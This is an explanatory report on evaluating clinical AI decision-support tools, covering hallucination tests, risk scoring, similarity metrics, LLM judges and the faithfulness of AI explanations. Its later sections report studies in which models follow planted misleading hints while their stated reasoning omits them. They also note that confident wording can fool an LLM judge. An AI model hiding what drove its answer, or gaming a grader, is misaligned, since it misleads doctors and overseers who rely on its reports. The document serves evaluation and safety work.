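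AutoMedica classified 12 of the 23 hallucinated answers as faithfulness hallucinations, where the information was correct but the source material did not support it, eight as citing the wrong guideline, and only seven as factual errors. Some answers had more than one problem. The difference in factual errors is therefore 1.6 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for all hallucinations. A split of zero to seven is still unlikely to be luck, since equally good systems would produce one that extreme less than 2% of the time.

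A better comparator would be a doctor who looks up the answer in NICE guidance or the BNF, as many would without the tool. This comparison would also show whether SmartGuideline saves time. Both comparators the FDA has suggested for generative AI devices are clinicians. The blood-culture study used the hospital's own antibiotic specialists, a demanding standard. *GP or ChatGPT?* used practising GPs with no special interest in antibiotics, which is closer to ordinary care. But it had only one GP from each country, and one doctor may be unusually good or bad.

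A general chatbot would be a fair comparator if doctors were already using one for these questions. The maker would then need to show that doctors were using it, and to test the version they used.

### Scoring the risk

The testers also scored each system's clinical risk under the risk-management standard ISO 14971. They rated hallucinations and omissions separately for likelihood and severity, then multiplied the highest likelihood score by the highest severity score to get the system's overall risk score.

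| | Hallucinations: likelihood, severity | Omissions: likelihood, severity | Highest likelihood × highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 (low) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3, 3 | 2, 1 | 3 × 3 = 9 (high) |

ISO 14971 leaves the manufacturer to set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. It does not prescribe these scales or this way of combining them, so a total of 2 means little until an assessor has examined the scores that produced it.

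The severity score for SmartGuideline's hallucinations is hard to defend. The testers gave it a 1 because they saw none, but severity measures how much harm an error would do if it happened. An invented dose is as dangerous from SmartGuideline as from ChatGPT. If SmartGuideline's hallucinations also got a 3 for severity, its total would rise from 2 to 6 with the same test results.

The testers based their likelihood scores on how often errors occurred, but the standard is about how likely harm is. A doctor may notice and ignore an obvious hallucination but write a prescription based on a plausible one. The test did not measure how often either happens.

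### Whether omissions are harmless

SmartGuideline's low total also depends on giving omissions the lowest severity. The testers reasoned that there was "no associated clinical risk" when the system produced no information, because the doctor had nothing to base a decision on, but by the same reasoning a tool that never answered any question would count as safe.

The argument is strongest when the screen is blank and the doctor has time to look elsewhere, because the doctor then mainly loses a few minutes. But a delay could be dangerous for a patient with suspected sepsis. A reply that there is not enough information can also mislead. A doctor who gets this reply when asking for the referral criteria for a leg ulcer may conclude that NICE has none, and not refer the patient.

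Partial omissions are more worrying because the answer looks complete, so the doctor has no reason to check it. For example, the antibiotic tool might recommend the right drug but leave out a warning to stop another medicine while taking it. SmartGuideline's testers defined an omission as a failure to answer, so an incomplete answer would not have counted as one. In the NOHARM benchmark, most of the severe errors were partial omissions.

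The MHRA has published views that contradict the testers' claim. In its workshop report, participants argued that missing information can do at least as much harm as a hallucination. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) lists the omission of clinically relevant information among the performance and safety risks that makers should control. Neither document is formal policy, but a maker that gave omissions the lowest severity should expect an assessor to object.

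### Asking the same question ten times

AutoMedica also put 1,000 questions to SmartGuideline ten times each and compared the 10,000 answers using text-similarity scores. The answers scored 0.58 on BLEU and 0.69 on ROUGE, which measure shared words and phrases. They scored 94% on BERT and 97% on SBERT, which use language models to estimate how similar the meanings are. The MHRA reports that most of the variation was in phrasing, not content.

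These scores cannot establish that for prescribing advice. ROUGE-1, the simplest version of ROUGE, counts the individual words that two texts share. The table compares two answers with "Give nitrofurantoin 50 mg by mouth four times a day for three days".

| Second answer | Same treatment? | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Give nitrofurantoin 500 mg by mouth four times a day for three days | No, ten times the dose | 0.92 |
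| Prescribe 50 mg nitrofurantoin orally every six hours, stopping after day three | Yes | 0.40 |

The overdose scores far higher than the harmless rewording because 12 of its 13 words match. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* treats a ROUGE-1 above 0.4 as close to the reference for long documents, and the overdose scores well above that. Scores based on meaning should recognise the harmless rewording, but they may also miss the overdose, since one number is a small part of the sentence. In the handoff-note study, clinicians assessed patient safety separately, and similarity scores cannot replace that assessment.

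Averaging makes the problem worse, because one answer in 10,000 that gave ten times the right dose would not visibly change any of the four scores. AutoMedica also reports a "semantic entropy" of 7, which it interprets as variation in exact wording. Researchers normally use that measure for variation in meaning, so an assessor should ask how the figure was calculated.

The maker of the antibiotic tool could extract the drug, dose, route, frequency and duration from every answer and count the patients for whom any of these changed between runs. Clinicians would then need to review only the changes. Ten runs per patient would find common inconsistencies but could easily miss rare ones. If the tool gave a particular patient the wrong dose in 2% of runs, ten runs would have an 82% chance of missing the error (0.98¹⁰).

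A tool that gives the same wrong dose ten times also gets a perfect consistency score. Repeating identical questions would not have revealed the leg ulcer problem, which appeared only when the wording changed.

### What a regulator could conclude

The SmartGuideline test used a control, random assignment and blinding, which are among the features the FDA looks for in valid scientific evidence. In the EU, it would mostly count as evidence of technical performance. An assessor could reasonably accept that the later version's answers seldom contain made-up information when its own guidelines cover the question.

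An answer with no hallucinations can still be bad advice, for example if it quotes a real passage of NICE guidance that does not apply to the patient. AutoMedica planned to use the rate of accurate answers as its main measure of effectiveness, but the published results give rates of hallucination and omission instead.

As with MedQA, the questions were tidier than a patient's record. They also came from national guidelines, but healthcare professionals at Imperial College London and its hospitals told AutoMedica that a really useful tool would need local guidance too. *An antibiotic chatbot*, by Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues, describes a system that gives antibiotic advice using only the guidelines of Oxford University Hospitals.

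The maker of the antibiotic tool could fix most of these weaknesses by using real records, grading accuracy and partial omissions, and publishing the agreement between graders. But if two specialists each spent five minutes on each of 436 answers, they would need about 73 hours between them, plus time to settle any disagreements, and the maker might have to pay for the same work again after a major update.

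## Using another AI model as the grader

AutoMedica's consistency test produced 10,000 answers. If two specialists had each spent five minutes on every answer, grading would have taken them nearly 1,700 hours in total. A language model can grade that many overnight, and again whenever the maker changes the product. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. The maker still has to show that the judge's grades are right, which takes some of the specialists' time.

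### How an LLM judge works

The maker sends the judge a prompt containing the patient's record, the tool's answer, a rubric and instructions for the reply. For the 84-year-old woman with poor kidney function, the maker might ask the judge to check whether every fact in the answer matches her record, and to reply "acceptable", "minor error" or "serious error" with a sentence explaining why. Ordinary software then counts the grades.

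Like any LLM, the judge may grade the same answer differently on a second run, and the sentence it writes to explain a grade is not a record of how it arrived at that grade. It can also hallucinate. For example, it may report an allergy that isn't in the patient's chart and therefore mark a good answer as dangerous.

Some judges compare two answers and pick the better one. This is useful for choosing between two versions of a product, but the better answer may still be dangerous, so setting a pass mark requires grading each answer on its own. It also helps to give the judge a correct answer written by specialists. Without one, the judge has to work out the right antibiotic itself, which it may not do reliably.

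Researchers also adopted AI judges because the older automatic scores were poor. ROUGE, for example, can give a near-perfect score to an answer containing a tenfold overdose. According to the minutes of an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2024, Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team evaluates AI-written radiology reports, said that traditional scores fail to capture medical context. The maker can at least instruct a judge to weigh a wrong dose more heavily than a change of wording.

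### How well judges match clinicians

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, is a well-known medical benchmark that uses an LLM as the judge. It has 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message that the tested model must answer. A group of 262 physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and those with negative points describe things a good answer should not contain. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks each criterion as met or not met, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

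Suppose a rubric for the antibiotic tool gave 10 points for a drug the guideline allows, 5 for stating how long to take it, and −9 for misstating the patient's allergies. An answer that did all three would score 6 out of a possible 15, or 40%.

Splitting quality into small yes-or-no decisions is a good design because it avoids having to define a score such as 7 for completeness. But adding up the points lets the good parts of an answer make up for a dangerous one. On a longer rubric worth 60 points, an answer that earned 55 and lost 10 for a dangerous dose would score 75%, while a harmless but thin answer that earned 40 would score 67%. A manufacturer using this method for a medical device would have to count serious errors separately.

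OpenAI compared the grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. It reached a macro F1 of about 0.71. This measure averages how well the grader identified criteria that physicians considered met and those they considered unmet. Perfect agreement would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.5 at most. The physicians disagreed with one another, and in five of the benchmark's seven themes GPT-4.1 matched their verdicts better than the average physician did.

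The grader was roughly as good as one more physician, but that check covered only a tiny part of the rubrics. OpenAI also used its own model to grade a group of models that included others it had made.

LLM judges of clinical text have also done well in other studies. VeriFact, a system that Garcia and colleagues cite, splits a hospital summary into individual statements and uses an LLM to check each one against the patient's record. In a 2025 study by its developers, it agreed with a clinician consensus up to 92.7% of the time, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. This comparison somewhat favors VeriFact, because a consensus is less erratic than a single clinician and therefore easier to match. In *Evaluating clinical AI summaries with large language models as judges*, Croxford and colleagues (2025) had LLMs score summaries of patient records. The best judge's scores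 had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with those of human evaluators, where 1 is perfect agreement, and it took only 22 seconds per summary.

These tasks mostly involve comparing a text with its source. Judges may do worse at assessing clinical reasoning. In the 2026 Chinese benchmark of guideline use, for example, the automated grading was weaker on that part of the test. For the antibiotic tool, a judge is therefore more promising for checking whether the stated allergies match the record than for deciding whether a specialist would accept an unusual drug.

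### The Philips test

Philips Healthcare tested an LLM judge in the AI Airlock pilot. Its product, Auto Impression, uses an LLM to write the "impression", the section of a radiology report that summarises the important findings. The product was at an early stage, and the MHRA states that the results do not imply any deficiency in it.

Philips started with radiology reports from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients from a Boston hospital. An LLM used them as models for 4,000 synthetic reports, keeping the format but changing the findings. Another LLM wrote impressions for both real and synthetic reports, and an LLM judge scored impressions from 0 to 10 on four qualities:

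- accuracy, meaning that the facts and values are right
- groundedness, meaning that everything in the impression comes from the report's findings
- completeness, meaning that nothing relevant is missing
- clarity, meaning that the language is concise and well organised

The judge also gave a reason for each score. Philips ran each evaluation ten times to measure how much the scores varied, but the case study does not include the spread. It also omits the models' names, so readers cannot tell whether the same model wrote and scored the text.

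Two certified radiologists then reviewed the judge's scores on 70 pairs of reports and impressions. For each quality, they said whether they agreed with the score.

| Quality | First radiologist agreed | Second radiologist agreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52 of 70 | 53 of 70 | 105 of 140 (75%) |
| Clarity | 63 of 70 | 54 of 70 | 117 of 140 (84%) |
| Groundedness | 53 of 70 | 56 of 70 | 109 of 140 (78%) |
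| Completeness | 46 of 70 | 45 of 70 | 91 of 140 (65%) |

The radiologists rejected more than a third of the completeness scores. This is the most worrying result for a maker of decision-support tools, because omissions are dangerous. It is also unclear exactly what the radiologists reviewed, since the case study describes a sample of 35 impressions (15 from the original reports and 20 written by an LLM) but gives results for 70 pairs without explaining where the others came from.

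Agreeing with a score is easier than independently giving the same one. The radiologists also gave their own scores from 0 to 10. One radiologist's scores had only "fair" agreement with the judge's, while the other's had fair to good agreement.

The judge consistently gave high scores, such as 9, which makes the agreement figures hard to interpret. Suppose 75 of 100 impressions deserve a 9 and the other 25 contain a mistake. A judge that gave every impression a 9 would agree with the radiologists 75% of the time and find none of the mistakes. Philips' judge was probably better than that, but an assessor would need to see its results on the impressions with mistakes separately.

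The judge also tended to lower an impression's groundedness score for leaving out a finding, which the radiologists counted against completeness instead. A low groundedness score could therefore mean that the impression contained invented information or that it left something out. Clearer definitions in the prompt, which the MHRA recommends, might fix this.

Impressions that included recommendations got higher scores whether or not the recommendations were appropriate. The radiologists found some of the recommendations useful, but others went too far, such as those for surgery, which a radiologist would not typically recommend. A judge with the same bias might give the antibiotic tool a higher score for suggesting a scan that the patient does not need.

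### When the radiologists disagree

The judge had faults, and the human standard was shaky too. On clarity, one radiologist rejected seven of the judge's scores and the other rejected 16, so they disagreed on at least nine.

They did even worse on a separate task, in which two radiologists from Philips' clinical team compared 20 real reports with their synthetic versions, using a five-point scale. The MHRA found a significant correlation between their grades only for the professionalism of the language in the real reports. That correlation was negative (−0.52), so one radiologist tended to give higher grades where the other gave lower ones. With so few reports and so many questions, this could be due to chance. The MHRA suggests that the sample may have been too small or that the radiologists needed more training in using the scale.

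A judge cannot agree closely with two experts who disagree with each other, so the maker of the antibiotic tool should measure agreement between its specialists before testing a judge against them. If their kappa is low, the maker should fix the rubric before testing the judge.

### The planted errors

Philips also planned a more direct test. The company took 20 real and 20 synthetic reports and added five types of clinically relevant error, making 100 altered reports from each set. The errors included swapping left and right, naming the wrong organ and turning a positive finding into a negative one. Philips predicted that the judge would correctly identify the errors.

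The case study describes how Philips planted the errors but does not report how many the judge caught. This is a serious gap, because an assessor can learn much more from the share of known errors a judge catches than from its general agreement with radiologists.

A companion test used small changes, called counterfactuals, to see whether the judge would ignore differences with no clinical importance. The case study gives no results for this test either, and its description is confusing because the counterfactuals ranged from single-character edits to changes of organ or side of the body, which it also lists as clinically relevant errors. A maker repeating the test should exclude those errors from the counterfactuals, since a judge should ignore a missing comma but not a switch from the left kidney to the right.

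### What regulators have said

The Airlock report identifies "circularity" as the main concern. If one LLM writes a text and another grades it, the second may reinforce the first one's errors and biases instead of checking them independently. The MHRA has not yet settled when such evidence is acceptable, and it recommends more research on AI evaluation of AI-generated data to support future guidance.

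Aldo Badano, who co-wrote the FDA scientists' paper on evaluation methods, told the November 2024 advisory meeting that model-based evaluation benefits from careful oversight. According to the FDA's minutes, his team was developing such evaluations for AI-written radiology impressions, the same kind of text that Philips used.

Garcia and colleagues (2025) argue that before a maker uses a judge to monitor a product already on sale, it must show that the judge adequately replicates human assessment. The maker must then recheck the judge periodically in case its performance drifts. A judge that helps decide whether a product goes on sale should arguably meet at least the same standard. For safety-critical uses, Garcia and colleagues think current evidence supports using judges alongside human evaluation but not in place of it.

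They also list known biases. The table gives a simple check for each one.

| Bias | Effect on the judge | Check for the antibiotic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Its choice between two answers depends on which comes first | Swap the answers and see whether the choice changes |
| Length | It prefers longer answers | Add harmless sentences to a bad answer and see whether the grade rises |
| Preference for its own output | It prefers text from the same model | Have several models word the same recommendation and compare the grades |

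Garcia and colleagues also warn about adversarial attacks, in which someone writes text to mislead the judge. Even without an attacker, a confident line such as "this follows the current guideline" might cause the judge to pass a bad recommendation. The maker can test this by adding the line to answers that specialists have already rejected.

Another danger is leakage, which in their paper means using evaluation results to build the model. If the maker keeps rewriting the tool's instructions until the judge's grades improve, the maker may only be learning what the judge scores highly. A developer could have raised the scores from Philips' judge just by adding more recommendations.

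The FDA's 2026 discussion paper sets no requirements, but its benchmarking principles cover the use of AI graders. According to Innolitics, the paper says its expectations that graders be independent of the device maker and the model developer "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM."

Innolitics concludes that an LLM judge is "admissible" if it is independent and qualified, and adds that the maker must validate it against a sample that humans have graded. The advice to validate is sound, but the conclusion about admissibility goes further than the sentence Innolitics quotes, which says that independence would matter if an LLM were the grader, not that the FDA will accept an LLM's grades. Innolitics also sells this kind of testing and has been asking the FDA to accept it since 2024.

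A judge model's independence is hard to establish. If the antibiotic tool runs on one company's foundation model, a judge from the same company would apparently fail the FDA's suggested test. A judge from another company would be independent of the model developer, but the tool's maker would still choose it, write its prompt and see its grades before deciding what to submit. The evidence would be stronger if an outside organisation ran the judge with its own prompt.

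The EU's main guidance on clinical evidence for software dates from 2020, before researchers began using LLM judges, so a notified body assessing a judge's grades has to apply more general requirements. For example, ISO 13485, the quality-management standard for device makers, requires them to validate software they use to measure whether a product meets its requirements. An LLM judge fits that description, so the notified body is likely to ask about the judge's version, prompt and error rates, as well as the grades.

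### How a judge's mistakes change the result

Suppose the antibiotic tool makes serious errors in 2% of 10,000 answers. The judge catches 90% of these errors, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the good answers.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Good answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 670 answers, so the tool appears to have an error rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Only 180 of the flagged answers, or 27%, are real errors. Good answers are so much more common than errors that even a small false-alarm rate produces most of the flags.

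If the maker knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the result. The apparent error rate is:

apparent rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, this is (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

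The formula is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate when errors are rare. If the true false-alarm rate were one percentage point lower, at 4%, the same 670 flags would mean an error rate of 3.1%, and the tool would miss a 2% limit. If it were one point higher, at 6%, they would mean an error rate of 0.8%, and the tool would meet the limit.

The maker can estimate the judge's false-alarm rate by running it on answers that specialists have accepted. If the judge flags 10 of 200 accepted answers, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 9%. After correcting for false alarms, the tool's serious error rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 5%. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point either side of 5% would take roughly 1,800 accepted answers, whereas specialists could test the 2% limit directly by grading 149 to 313 answers.

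Overall agreement is a poor substitute for these two rates. The judge in the table is right on 9,490 of the 10,000 answers, or 94.9%, but a useless judge that passed every answer would be right on 98%. Innolitics once proposed having engineers and radiologists audit an LLM grader, with a target of more than 95% acceptance. For a tool with a 2% error rate, a judge that passed every answer could meet that target, while the more useful judge in the table would just miss it.

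### When the judge shares the tool's blind spots

The correction also assumes that the judge detects the tool's errors as often as it detected errors during its own validation. This may be false if both models were trained on similar text. For example, both might have learned that trimethoprim is a good first choice for a urinary infection, because many older guidelines recommended it. If the hospital has since dropped the drug because of resistance, the tool may still recommend it and the judge may mark that recommendation as correct.

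Suppose 120 of the tool's 200 serious errors come from shared mistakes like this one, and the judge misses them all. It catches 90% of the other 80, which is 72, and still wrongly flags 490 good answers. That makes 562 flags, or 5.62%. If the maker believes the catch rate is 90%, the formula gives:

(0.0562 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.007

The tool now appears to make serious errors in 0.7% of cases, well below the 2% limit, although its true rate is 2%. The judge actually caught only 36% of serious errors (72 of 200). Using that rate in the formula would give the right answer, but the maker would have no reason to do so.

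Validation with planted errors could easily produce this mistake. People tend to plant errors that are easy to describe, such as a tenfold dose or the wrong kidney, and a judge may be good at finding those. The tool's own errors look plausible to a language model because a language model wrote them. The maker should measure the catch rate on errors the tool itself has made.

Giving the judge the hospital's guideline and a specialist's answer would reduce the problem, as would using a model from another developer. Neither would fully solve it, because LLMs from different companies are trained on much of the same medical literature. Innolitics' proposal included a second LLM to check the first judge, but two judges can also miss the same errors. A specialist who has not seen the judge's grade is a better check.

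### Validating a judge for the antibiotic tool

The maker could validate a judge in the following steps.

1. Give the judge only the work that needs it. Ordinary software can compare the drug and dose with the guideline's limits for the patient's kidney function. The judge can check whether the stated facts match the record and whether any warnings are missing, using three grades: acceptable, minor error and serious error.
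2. Choose a judge from a different developer than the tool's foundation model. Write and adjust its prompt on a practice set of answers, then fix the prompt, model version and settings.
3. Collect new answers for the validation, and have two specialists grade them without seeing the judge's grades.
4. Include enough serious errors. At a 2% error rate, 300 ordinary answers would contain only about six. If the judge caught five of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to over 99%. The maker can add real errors from earlier versions of the tool until it has about 100. If the judge catches 90 of those, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%.
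5. Report the catch rate for each kind of error, and keep planted errors separate from real ones. A judge that catches 98% of invented allergies and 40% of missing warnings should not be grading warnings.
6. Run the judge several times on each answer and carry out the bias checks. If a grade changes between runs, send the answer to a specialist.
7. Set the lowest acceptable catch rate and the highest acceptable false-alarm rate before looking at the results. If the judge fails and the maker rewrites its prompt, repeat the validation on new answers.

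The validation applies to one judge, one prompt and one kind of product. It must be repeated for a new version of the judge, and also for a new version of the tool, which may make different errors.

Specialists should still check for serious errors even when the judge has passed its own test. Suppose the maker runs the tool on the records of 3,000 different patients and the judge flags 160 answers. Specialists review every flagged answer and confirm 14 serious errors. They also grade a random sample of 300 of the 2,840 answers that the judge did not flag, and find no serious errors. By the rule of three, the serious error rate among the unflagged answers is probably below 1%, which means up to about 28 missed errors. Adding the 14 confirmed errors gives at most about 42 in 3,000, or 1.4%. The limit for future patients would be slightly higher, because these 3,000 are only a sample.

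This method does not need the correction formula because specialists remove the false alarms by hand and the random sample limits the number of missed errors, even if the judge has an unsuspected blind spot.

The specialists in this example grade 460 answers. They could have tested the 2% limit without a judge by grading 313, so the judge did not save them work on the main pass mark. But if the true error rate is about 0.5%, those 313 answers would probably have contained only one or two serious errors. With the judge, the specialists found 14, which gives the maker a much better idea of which patients are at risk and what to fix.

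## Judging the reasons a tool displays

Graders can show that the antibiotic tool's advice is usually right without showing that the reasons it displays are trustworthy. Those reasons matter because a doctor may use them to decide whether to accept the advice, and in the US they can help keep a tool outside FDA review.

Suppose a tool recommends nitrofurantoin. It links to a page of the hospital's guideline, lists the kidney result and the last urine culture as the main factors, gives a paragraph of reasoning and adds "confidence: 90%". People use the word "explanation" for all four, but each needs a different test.

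### Four kinds of explanation

Cited sources are the easiest to check. Software can confirm that the linked passage exists and comes from the current guideline. A specialist then has to judge whether the passage supports the recommendation and applies to the patient.

Neither check shows that the model used the passage. The maker can test this by editing a copy of the guideline. If the real guideline rules out nitrofurantoin below a kidney clearance of 45 ml per minute, the maker can lower the limit to 30 in the copy and rerun the case of a patient whose clearance is 38. If the tool still avoids nitrofurantoin because of her kidneys, it is probably relying on its training rather than the guideline it cites.

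**Feature weights** estimate how much each input contributed to an output. A common method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Suppose a model's chance of recommending nitrofurantoin depends on two pieces of information:

| What the model sees | Chance of recommending nitrofurantoin |
|---|---|
| Neither result | 60% |
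| Only a culture resistant to trimethoprim | 90% |
| Only poor kidney function | 20% |
| Both | 30% |

If the culture comes first, it adds 30 percentage points and the kidney result then takes away 60. If the kidney result comes first, it takes away 40 and the culture then adds 10. SHAP averages the two orders, so the culture gets +20 and the kidney result −50, which together account for the fall from 60% to 30%. With more inputs, SHAP averages over many more orders.

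LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of one patient's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula that roughly predicts how the output changes for records close to the original.

A reviewer can check that irrelevant inputs, such as the ward number, get almost no weight, and that the two methods broadly agree. But a weight of −50 doesn't show that the kidney result should have counted that much. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues point out in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) that these methods show which features influenced a prediction, but not what associations the model learned.

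**Step-by-step reasoning** is text that leads from the patient's details to the tool's advice. A reviewer can compare each stated fact with the patient's record and judge whether the conclusion follows. Finding out whether those steps produced the advice takes an experiment, because the text alone cannot show it.

**Stated uncertainty** can be tested against results. If the tool labels 100 recommendations "90%" and only 70 are acceptable, it is overconfident. A tool that is right 90% of the time and always displays "90%" passes this test, but the number doesn't help a doctor find the risky cases, so the maker should also check that low-confidence recommendations are wrong more often than high-confidence ones. If the LLM writes the percentage itself, the figure is generated text like the rest of the answer and may have little to do with the model's internal probabilities.

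### What OncoFlow tested

The company OncoFlow tried several of these methods in the AI Airlock pilot. Its tool helps the specialists who meet to plan cancer treatment. One part extracts facts from pathology and radiology reports, and another matches the patient to treatment guidelines.

The team expected simple software to be easier to explain and LLMs to perform better. They compared a rule-based system, an LLM further trained on clinical data, and a hybrid that used rules for items such as dates and an LLM for harder ones like whether the cancer had spread. The data were 9,000 pathology reports and 3,000 radiology reports on breast cancer patients at Barts Health, an NHS trust in London.

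The rules handled dates and numbers well but did badly on anything more complex. The final LLM configuration extracted clinical facts with up to 90% accuracy. For treatment matching, the best LLM with retrieval was 92% accurate at finding the relevant national and European guidelines and 100% accurate at matching drug protocols. Testing also found a hallucination rate of 3.4% and a tendency to overgeneralise where the guidelines had gaps.

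These results don't establish a trade-off between performance and explainability. The MHRA reports accuracy figures for the models but no explainability scores, and the rule-based system was too inaccurate to be a realistic alternative, however clear its workings were.

In the SHAP analysis, the most influential features for data extraction were distant metastasis (spread to other parts of the body) and HER2 status, a tumour marker that guides the choice of drugs. In the LIME analysis, lymph node involvement and tumour size had the most weight in treatment suggestions. Cancer specialists would expect all four to matter. This is some reassurance that the model was not relying on quirks in how the hospital formats its reports, but it is not evidence that the model suggested the right treatments.

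OncoFlow also prompted the LLM to explain its steps. The team found the explanations useful for tracing possible errors, which is a good reason to have them during development. The case study does not include a test of whether the stated steps influenced the output.

### What clinicians say they want

OncoFlow surveyed 16 clinicians about explanations in decision-support tools, and 75% said understanding the AI's reasoning was "extremely important". When asked how much detail they wanted, 44% chose a full breakdown of the data and the algorithm's logic, 38% chose step-by-step reasoning and 19% were satisfied with a brief summary. Nobody wanted the tool to leave out its uncertainty, and only one clinician was comfortable accepting a recommendation with no reasoning.

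With 16 people, 75% means 12, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 93%. The larger problem is that the survey measured preferences, and a doctor can want an explanation, feel more confident after reading it and still make the same mistake.

The same problem affects a test in which 19 trainee GPs assessed some of SmartGuideline's answers. The MHRA reports that 83% found moderate or strong explainability. It adds that the test did not establish how much explainability clinicians need before they trust a tool, and that the amount probably varies with their knowledge and how well they know the patient.

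According to the MHRA's report, which is not formal policy, participants in a March 2025 Airlock workshop on explainability held a range of views but agreed that different people need different explanations. Developers need to find faults, regulators need evidence of safety, clinicians need to decide whether to trust a particular recommendation, and patients mostly need to know, in plain language, how someone reached a decision on their care.

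They also warned that too much detail can overload a doctor and too little can encourage blind trust. One suggested remedy was a short summary that the doctor can expand. That would suit a busy ward, although safety warnings should be in the summary rather than in the part that most doctors never open.

### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the output. One way to test this is to remove something the explanation relies on and see whether the output changes.

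Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model answered in up to five steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each step. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

The other 90% of the reasons may still have been true. Suppose a patient is severely allergic to trimethoprim and also has a culture resistant to it. The antibiotic tool could use both facts and still avoid trimethoprim when either one is missing. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) likewise criticizes removing one step at a time, because this cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that duplicates information that remains.

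In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models, most of them smaller, using 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8% on average. When two models recommend the same antibiotic, their agreement may therefore be weak evidence for the reasons either one gives.

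Bolla and colleagues also found that removing cited concepts changed a smaller share of correct answers (21%) than incorrect ones (40%). They suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Another possible explanation is that models tend to be less certain about questions they get wrong, so almost any edit may change the answer. Some answers would change even if the researchers repeated the question unaltered.

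The method has another weakness. The paper's worked example counts DiGeorge syndrome among the necessary concepts, but the model inferred that diagnosis and the printed case summary does not mention it, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

### Adding a misleading hint

The opposite approach is to add information that should not affect the answer and check whether the explanation mentions its influence. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each question that falsely labelled a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

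Patient records contain many hints about the answer, which exam questions usually don't. A note from the previous shift might read "probably needs trimethoprim", and the antibiotic tool might follow it but cite only the guideline as its reason. The doctor would then wrongly think the tool had independently confirmed a colleague's opinion.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a much larger test of 12 reasoning models, which write out lengthy working before they answer. The 498 questions covered general academic subjects and graduate-level science. The test used six types of hint, all pointing to a wrong option. For example, one cited a Stanford professor's opinion, another told the model it had chosen that option in an earlier conversation, and another put the option in a hidden "answer key".

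Models changed their answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. According to the LLM judge that graded the working text, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. A second grading method gave an overall rate of 82.6%, so the figure depends partly on how researchers define an acknowledgement.

The models also acknowledged the hint from the professor more often (53.9% of the time) than the hint from their own supposed earlier answer (35.5%). Any tool that can see its previous recommendations may therefore repeat an old one and present it as a fresh assessment.

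For a medical product, the most important result is the difference between the working text and the final answer. A rough keyword count found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Doctors would normally see only the answer. Displaying the working text as well would reveal more, but for some models it typically runs to more than 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is too long for a doctor to read before prescribing for a bladder infection.

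### Unfaithful or incomplete?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers read too much into explanations that omit a hint. A short text cannot describe everything that happens inside a model, so such an explanation may be incomplete without being false.

The researchers tested this on three small models. When the reasoning did not mention a hint, they replaced it with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases in many tests, and in up to 60% in one, so the reasoning had influenced those answers. They also generated many explanations for each question. With 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. More attempts hardly raised the chance of mentioning hints in hidden data or visual marks.

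A missing hint does not make the rest of an explanation worthless, but a doctor reads only one explanation, not 16. If it leaves out the colleague's note that changed the recommendation, the omission misleads the doctor, whether researchers call the text unfaithful or incomplete.

All these experiments used multiple-choice questions and none tested a finished medical product, so their rates should not be applied to the antibiotic tool. But they show that a grader cannot establish faithfulness by reading an explanation, however correct and complete it looks, so the maker has to test faithfulness separately.

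### Do explanations help doctors catch mistakes?

Even a faithful explanation works as a safeguard only if it helps doctors make better decisions. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised experiment with 457 US hospital clinicians. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing problems. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

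| What the clinicians saw | Change from their 73% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
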